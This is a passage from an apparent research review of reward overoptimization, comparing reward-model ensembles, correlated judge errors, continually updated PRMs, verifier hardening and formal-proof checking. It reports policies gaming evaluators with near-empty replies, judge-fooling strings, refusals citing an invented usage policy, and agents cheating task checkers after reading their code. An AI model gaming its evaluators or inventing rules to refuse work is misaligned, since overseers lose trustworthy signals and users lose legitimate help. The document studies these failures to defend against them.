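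A run can also fail without any jump. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the judge's scores kept rising while the larger model's scores fell. A fast rise, like the one in Tiwari and colleagues' run against the Qwen PRM, isn't a clear signal either, because it may look like successful learning. KL divergence grows in healthy runs too. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so only a clear break from that trend would be a useful warning.

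Less varied outputs are also an ambiguous sign, because a policy that has learned the right answer to a problem repeats itself too. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable outputs are, as a sign that training is going well. Similar outputs across different problems are a clearer warning sign, since different problems rarely have the same answer.

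The size of the gradient is a newer candidate signal of overoptimization. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller policy against the judge, the gradient grew as the exploit took hold. On the summarization task, it rose and fell with the reward model's error. But a broad, flat exploit would not produce a large gradient, and a policy that has collapsed onto a single reply has no reward gradient at all under GRPO. A small gradient could therefore mean that training is going well or that it has failed completely.

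A second reward model provides a further check. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other only to score it. If the two scores drift apart, the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. A developer with only easy labels could do the same and compare the scores on hard problems, but the comparison won't reveal errors that both models make.

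Reading the outputs may be more reliable than any of these measures when the exploit is crude. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs in one study of rubric-based rewards. In another study, language models looking for cheating in programming tasks scored 0.63 out of 1 when they could compare ten attempts, but between 0 and 0.4 on cheats that depended on a program's meaning. A person can spot an empty reply at once but may miss a subtle gap in a long proof.

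### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble scores each solution with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

Worst case: the lowest of r₁ to r_k

Variance-penalized: mean − λ · variance

The variance measures how much the models disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from three reward models, with λ at 1.

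| Solution to a hard problem | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, standard method | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correct, unfamiliar method | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, fools two models | 1.00, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Wrong, fools all three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, fools none | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

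The mean ranks the solution that fools two models above the correct one with a standard method. The other two rules reverse that order, although the variance penalty would not if λ were 0.5. But the worst-case rule is so conservative that it ranks the correct solution with an unfamiliar method below a wrong solution that fools none of the models. This matters on hard problems, where Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators already reject many correct solutions. The solution that fools all three models comes first in every column, so no rule helps against it.

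### The first trials and their successors

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

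Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where both conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce quality. With clean labels, disagreement among the five models nearly tripled as a policy was trained on their mean score, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting some models but not others.

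Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

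The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the outputs of a policy optimized against one of them, and disagreed more if their pretraining differed. On a summarization task, choosing the best of several outputs with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of models that shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained models raised it to 90%.

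Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers, because a summary with little content contains few errors. Ensembles made little difference on this second task. Its short summaries resemble the near-empty replies of policies trained against PRMs.

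Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where ensemble members disagree. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but far from that data they may all extend the same pattern and agree on a wrong score.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several small scoring layers on one shared language model and takes the lowest score, a rule that Eisenstein and colleagues had found inferior overall. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) builds several expert components into one reward model and then merges them. It also cites a finding that ensembles whose members differ in small sets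 of added weights resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their final layer. Sharing more of the model saves computation but probably also makes the members' errors more alike.

### Agreement among models with the same training

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models from seven families provided little more independent information than two independent judges would. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

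Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel with independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

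Difficulty mattered somewhat. On items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number fell to 1.93, because the best judges made mistakes on the same hard items. Having the judges reason in writing also made their errors more alike. These were judgements about language, where the right answer can be debatable, so the exact numbers may not carry over to mathematics.

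Reward models trained on the same easy problems have more in common than those nine judges, because they share their labels and often their base model. If easy correct solutions nearly always have tidy working, every model in the ensemble can learn to reward tidiness, and nothing in the easy data would correct this. On hard problems, all of them would then give high scores to tidy but wrong solutions.

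A few shared errors are enough to undo most of an ensemble's benefit. Suppose three reward models each accept 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy is rewarded only when all three accept. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts at a 2% pass rate. We assume the models reject correct solutions independently in every row except the last, where they always agree.

| Wrongful acceptances | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Correct share of accepted |
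|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17 | 8 | 69% |
| Half of each model's are common to all three | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| Identical models | 19 | 196 | 9% |

The ensemble removes most of the errors that its members don't share, but it leaves all the shared ones, which training could then make more common.

Models with different origins can also share exploitable errors. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy against a small Qwen judge that reasoned before scoring. The policy learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The larger model whose scores the judge had learned to imitate rated these replies highly. So did GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training and preferred the policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. An ensemble of all three judges would probably have given these replies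 high scores too.

Better ways of counting votes can recover only part of the loss. The standard methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks by modeling the judges' shared errors, but they note that neither study tested its methods inside reinforcement learning.

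None of these trials trained a policy on hard problems against an ensemble of reward models trained on easy ones. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. trained policies against ensembles but did not vary difficulty, while Kohli compared easier and harder items but trained no policy. A direct test would train several reward models on easy problems, some with the same pretraining and some without, and measure how often they accept the same wrong solutions to hard problems before and after a policy trains against them. Researchers could do this with existing mathematics datasets, but a developer without answers to the hard problems could measure only how often the models agree, not how often they accept the same wrong solution.

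## Trials of updated reward models and small amounts of ground truth

KL penalties, ensembles, and the Clip, Delta and minimum rules for combining step scores leave the evaluator with only what it learned from easy problems. Other remedies give it new information, such as the policy's latest attempts, known exploits or a limited number of true answers. Most of these improved results in the experiments that tested them, but many relied on answers to the problems the policy was trained on, which easy-to-hard training lacks.

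### Retraining a PRM on the policy's latest attempts

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update a PRM at every step of policy training. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels, because the PRM is itself a language model and its reward for each token is a log ratio of two probabilities:

reward for a token = β · log [π_PRM(token) / π_ref(token)]

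Here π_ref is a reference model, normally a copy of the starting policy, and β is 0.05. A token that the PRM considers twice as likely as the reference does earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, so a right-or-wrong label on the solution is enough to train all of them. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes four attempts at each of 256 problems.
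2. A program marks every attempt against the answer key and drops problems on which the policy succeeds too often or too rarely.
3. The PRM scores each token of the remaining attempts.
4. The PRM trains on those attempts and their marks.
5. The policy trains on two advantages added together, one from the PRM's scores and one from the answer key.

After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests. The same policy trained on the answer key alone averaged 36.9%, and the starting policy averaged 28.8%. The main drawback is having to run and train a second 7-billion-parameter model.

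To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and froze it. At first it was highly accurate at telling correct attempts from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy trained, while PRMs that kept learning became more accurate. Exploitation may not explain the whole decline, because a stronger policy also makes mistakes that are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found with fixed solutions.

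PRIME's fresh labels all come from the answer key, so it still uses labels on hard problems. It also skips most of the hardest problems, because its filter removes a problem when all four attempts fail, which happens 92% of the time at a 2% pass rate.

A developer with only easy labels could update the PRM on the policy's new attempts at easy problems. If the policy began adding a confirming sentence to every solution, including wrong ones, the PRM would learn that the sentence is not evidence of correctness. It would not learn to discount a trick that the policy used only on hard problems. Cui and colleagues did not test this approach, and their type of PRM may be a poor choice for it. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards built from probability ratios can generalize worse to unfamiliar data than ordinary reward models, possibly because the ratio-based rewards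 rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

### Updates without new labels

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model without an answer key. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activations while generating an answer. They had found that answers with similar hidden states tended to get similar scores and the same human preference labels.

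In each round, the policy writes a group of answers to every prompt, and the software stores the hidden states from the policy's last layer. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of each answer, and a small output layer turns the result into a score. The policy trains on these scores. The reward model then trains to prefer the answers it scored highest in each group to those it scored lowest, and a further loss term widens the gaps between scores within a group. Only the added attention layer and the output layer change, so the updates take little compute.

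With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 32.6% to 39.4%. Updating only the output layer, without hidden states, gave 33.9%. In runs with a different algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate from 38.2% to 26.4%, so the hidden states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

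R2M trains without labels on hard problems, but its preference pairs cannot correct a confident mistake. If a group contains an exploit that scores 1.0, a correct solution at 0.9 and six poor attempts at 0.2, the exploit becomes the preferred answer, and the update trains the reward model to favour it more strongly. If all eight attempts are wrong, one of them still becomes the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues tested R2M on chat and summarization, using similar kinds of prompts for training and testing. It is still unknown whether a policy's hidden states would help a reward model judge mathematics harder than its training problems.

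### Spending more computation to label harder proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, obtained new labels by having a model check each proof many times. They first collected 17,503 contest problems, mostly olympiad-style, and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train an evaluator to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score.

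The evaluator could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether each reported flaw was real. After they added its grades to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Some of that rise could be overoptimization, because the evaluator was trained to raise those same grades.

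A separate model learned to write proofs, with the evaluator's score as most of its reward. As it improved, its errors became harder to find, and the evaluator needed labels for the new proofs. The team produced them as follows:

1. The evaluator writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a flaw several times, and a majority must confirm it.
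3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown out.

Repeating the analysis helps when the evaluator finds a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that figure falls to 47%, and if the chance is zero, extra analyses add nothing. The meta-verifier is necessary because false alarms also accumulate. If 5% of analyses report a nonexistent flaw in a correct proof, 64 analyses will include at least one false alarm 96% of the time.

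In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the evaluator's scores. But the system produced them with a heavy search at test time, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. Shao and colleagues don't compare the system with one whose evaluator stayed fixed, so the contribution of the automatic labels is unknown.

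Of the updating methods, this is the closest to the easy-to-hard idea, since people label the proofs they can judge and the system labels the rest. However, even the starting labels were for hard problems, because experts scored proofs of olympiad problems. The remaining risk is that the evaluator always misses some kind of flaw. A proof with that flaw would pass every check and get a label of 1, and training on it would lead the next evaluator to accept more proofs like it.

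### Learning to check from reference solutions

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) builds on the observation that a model often misses an error by itself but finds it when shown a correct solution. One copy of a model acts as a teacher and sees the problem, an attempt and the reference solution. A second copy sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to match the teacher's feedback word by word, so it can work without reference solutions after training. Training also rewards it for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt.

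Wu and Raghunathan used the evaluator to guide revision. The policy writes a solution, the evaluator criticizes it, and the policy tries again, for up to 20 rounds or until the evaluator accepts. "Hard" problems were those that Qwen3-8B solved in under 20% of attempts, and "hardest" problems were those it failed in all 32 attempts. The table gives the percentage of final solutions that were correct.

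| Policy and evaluator | Mathematics, hard | Science, hard | Science, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no evaluator | | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained evaluator | 20.6 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained evaluator | 27.4 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no evaluator | 17.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 |

With the untrained evaluator, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed the same, so overoptimization occurred even though the policy's parameters did not change. When the two evaluators accepted at the same rate, the trained evaluator's approvals were three to five times as likely to be correct.

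The paper then trained a policy inside this loop, starting from one that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key. The evaluator only gave advice, so the experiment does not show whether a policy could exploit the evaluator's verdicts if they were the reward.

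As tested, this method requires reference solutions to hard problems, and training the policy also requires the answers to those problems. In principle, one could train the evaluator only on easy problems, where references are available. That would directly test whether skill at finding errors carries over from easy problems to hard ones, and Wu and Raghunathan's split by pass rate would suit this test well.

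### Retraining evaluators on known exploits

Some wrong solutions are easy to label even when the problem is hard. An empty reply or a single colon is wrong whatever the correct answer is, so developers can add such replies to an evaluator's training data without solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi describe a trial of retraining the judge that five of ten policies had learned to exploit. Researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. Across ten new runs, the mean number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had inflated the original mean. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases, so a policy might also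 find them in a different or longer run. The trial covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

One answer is to keep searching for flaws after each fix. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a computing task. They first moved each checker to a separate environment that the agent could not alter. Then one model looked for ways to pass without doing the task, another patched the checker, and the search began again on the patched version. The models that searched and patched were weaker than those used to test the patched checkers. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, on 102 tasks, as percentages of attempts.

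| Checker | Solves the task honestly | Cheats successfully | Cheats successfully after reading the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After repeated search and repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Repairing exploits over repeated rounds worked better than collecting up to 15 and repairing them all at once, which left the last figure at 72.5% or higher. But a model that could read the code still cheated in most attempts. Zeng and colleagues asked models to cheat and did not train a policy against the repaired checkers.

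Before accepting a patch, they replayed known honest solutions to make sure the checker still passed them. A developer without correct solutions to hard problems could still retrain the reward model on crude exploits and confirm that it rejects them, but could check only on easy problems that it still accepts good work.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

Where an answer key exists, it can limit how much the PRM influences training. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the key alone whenever a group contains both correct and wrong attempts. The PRM supplies the advantages only in groups where every attempt is wrong. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of the harder DAPO set.

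In these groups, a step's advantage is the sum of its own and all later PRM scores, standardized over all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% with a 7-billion-parameter one. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the study, accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when the PRM was the main reward instead.

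Agrawal and colleagues credit part of the protection to the normalization, which cancels any trick that shifts or rescales every step's value equally. Ordinary GRPO does the same for solution scores, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. Normalization also doesn't remove the benefit of adding steps. Suppose two failed attempts have four and eight steps, all scored 0.5. Their first steps then have advantages of 0.08 and 1.90, so training reinforces the longer attempt's first step more strongly, even though its steps scored no higher.

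Limiting the PRM to groups with no correct attempt probably matters more. A trick that earns reward in those groups is penalized as a wrong answer whenever another attempt at the same problem succeeds. This protection is weakest on hard problems. At a 2% pass rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so the PRM determines most of the updates. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on OlympiadBench and DAPO, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

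The opposite arrangement uses a model's judgement only when a solution is correct. In Tu, Li and Wen's *H2R* (2026), a wrong solution receives no reward, while a correct one gets 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, as scored by a language model. Rewarding the reasoning in wrong solutions as well lowered accuracy from 45.65% to 39.13%, a difference of only three problems on the 46-problem test set. More convincingly, 34.2% of the wrong solutions in that run received a high score for reasoning. Rewarding reasoning only in correct solutions is safer, but it gives no guidance on problems that the policy always fails.

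Both methods need labels on hard problems, since they must know which attempts are correct. Occasional access to ground truth may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs with planted errors, using an accurate checker at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed rather than stalled. Preventing a collapse required an accurate checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

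### Buying answers for a fifth of the problems

If a developer can obtain answers to some hard problems, the choice of problems matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first trained a policy on its own majority answers, and training collapsed as it had in Shafayat and colleagues' runs. Training stayed stable when they ignored the problems on which the most common answer was wrong, which showed that those wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

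They estimate the value of a true answer by comparing two lists of advantages, one that GRPO would compute with the true answer and one that it would compute with the policy's majority answer. The value is the length of the difference between the lists. The table shows the calculation for a group of eight attempts, five of which share a wrong answer.

| Correct attempts among the other three | Value of the true answer |
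|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

A true answer adds nothing when the majority is already right. It helps most when the policy solves the problem fairly often but its correct attempts are outvoted. If none of the eight attempts is correct, the true answer only removes a bad signal, because all of them then get no reward.

The developer can't know this value before obtaining the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it from the policy's hidden states, the lengths of its solutions and how often its answers agree. The first picks out problems whose majority answer is probably right, and training uses those answers at reduced weight. The second ranks the remaining problems by expected value. The developer obtains correct answers for the highest-ranked, up to 20% of all problems, and training skips the rest. Each new answer also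 gives the classifiers another training example.

With this many true answers, accuracy came much closer to that of training on all of them. Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse, and the error rate on hard problems helps to explain why. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Obtaining true answers for a random fifth of such problems would leave about 59% of them with wrong labels. Even if every true answer replaced a wrong label, 53% would still be wrong, so on problems this hard, preventing collapse must depend largely on skipping doubtful cases. Shafayat and colleagues had avoided collapse by skipping alone, when they trained on only the easiest third of problems.

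The method needs someone to supply answers during training, because the choice of which problems to label depends on the policy's latest attempts. Wang and colleagues also define success by the best checkpoint, and finding it takes more labels. The method therefore counts as training with a small number of labels on hard problems. If experts could answer only the easy problems, the developer could not get answers to many of the problems that the method ranks first.

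### Replacing the label with a formal proof

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses no human answers. It takes the most common answer among the policy's attempts at a problem, and a prover tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the prover succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer receive the reward. If it finds no proof, the method discards the majority answer and assigns rewards that average zero across the attempts, to avoid reinforcing an unproved answer.

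Training this way came close to training on true answers for three models. For one of them, Gupta and Joshi report averages over nine benchmarks of 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with true answers. The method requires translating each problem and answer into Lean and then searching for a proof. Checking only the majority answer limits this work to one candidate per problem, but a correct answer that appears once among many wrong ones never reaches the prover. This will usually happen on a problem with a 2% pass rate.

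Checking answers with Lean proofs counts as training without labels on hard problems, and it is the only one of these methods that gets new information about those problems from outside the models' own judgement. It works where a problem can be stated formally and the prover is strong enough, and in those cases an easy-trained reward model is unnecessary. Errors are still possible because Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi put the whole procedure's precision at 84.5%, so roughly one approval in six is wrong, and a policy could learn to favour answers that are easy to prove only because they are mistranslated.

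A weaker checker can still help if it is only used to adjust the weights in a majority vote. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25–39% of the answers approved by a checker with software tools were correct. Giving those answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 model-benchmark combinations, but discarding every answer the checker rejected made results worse.
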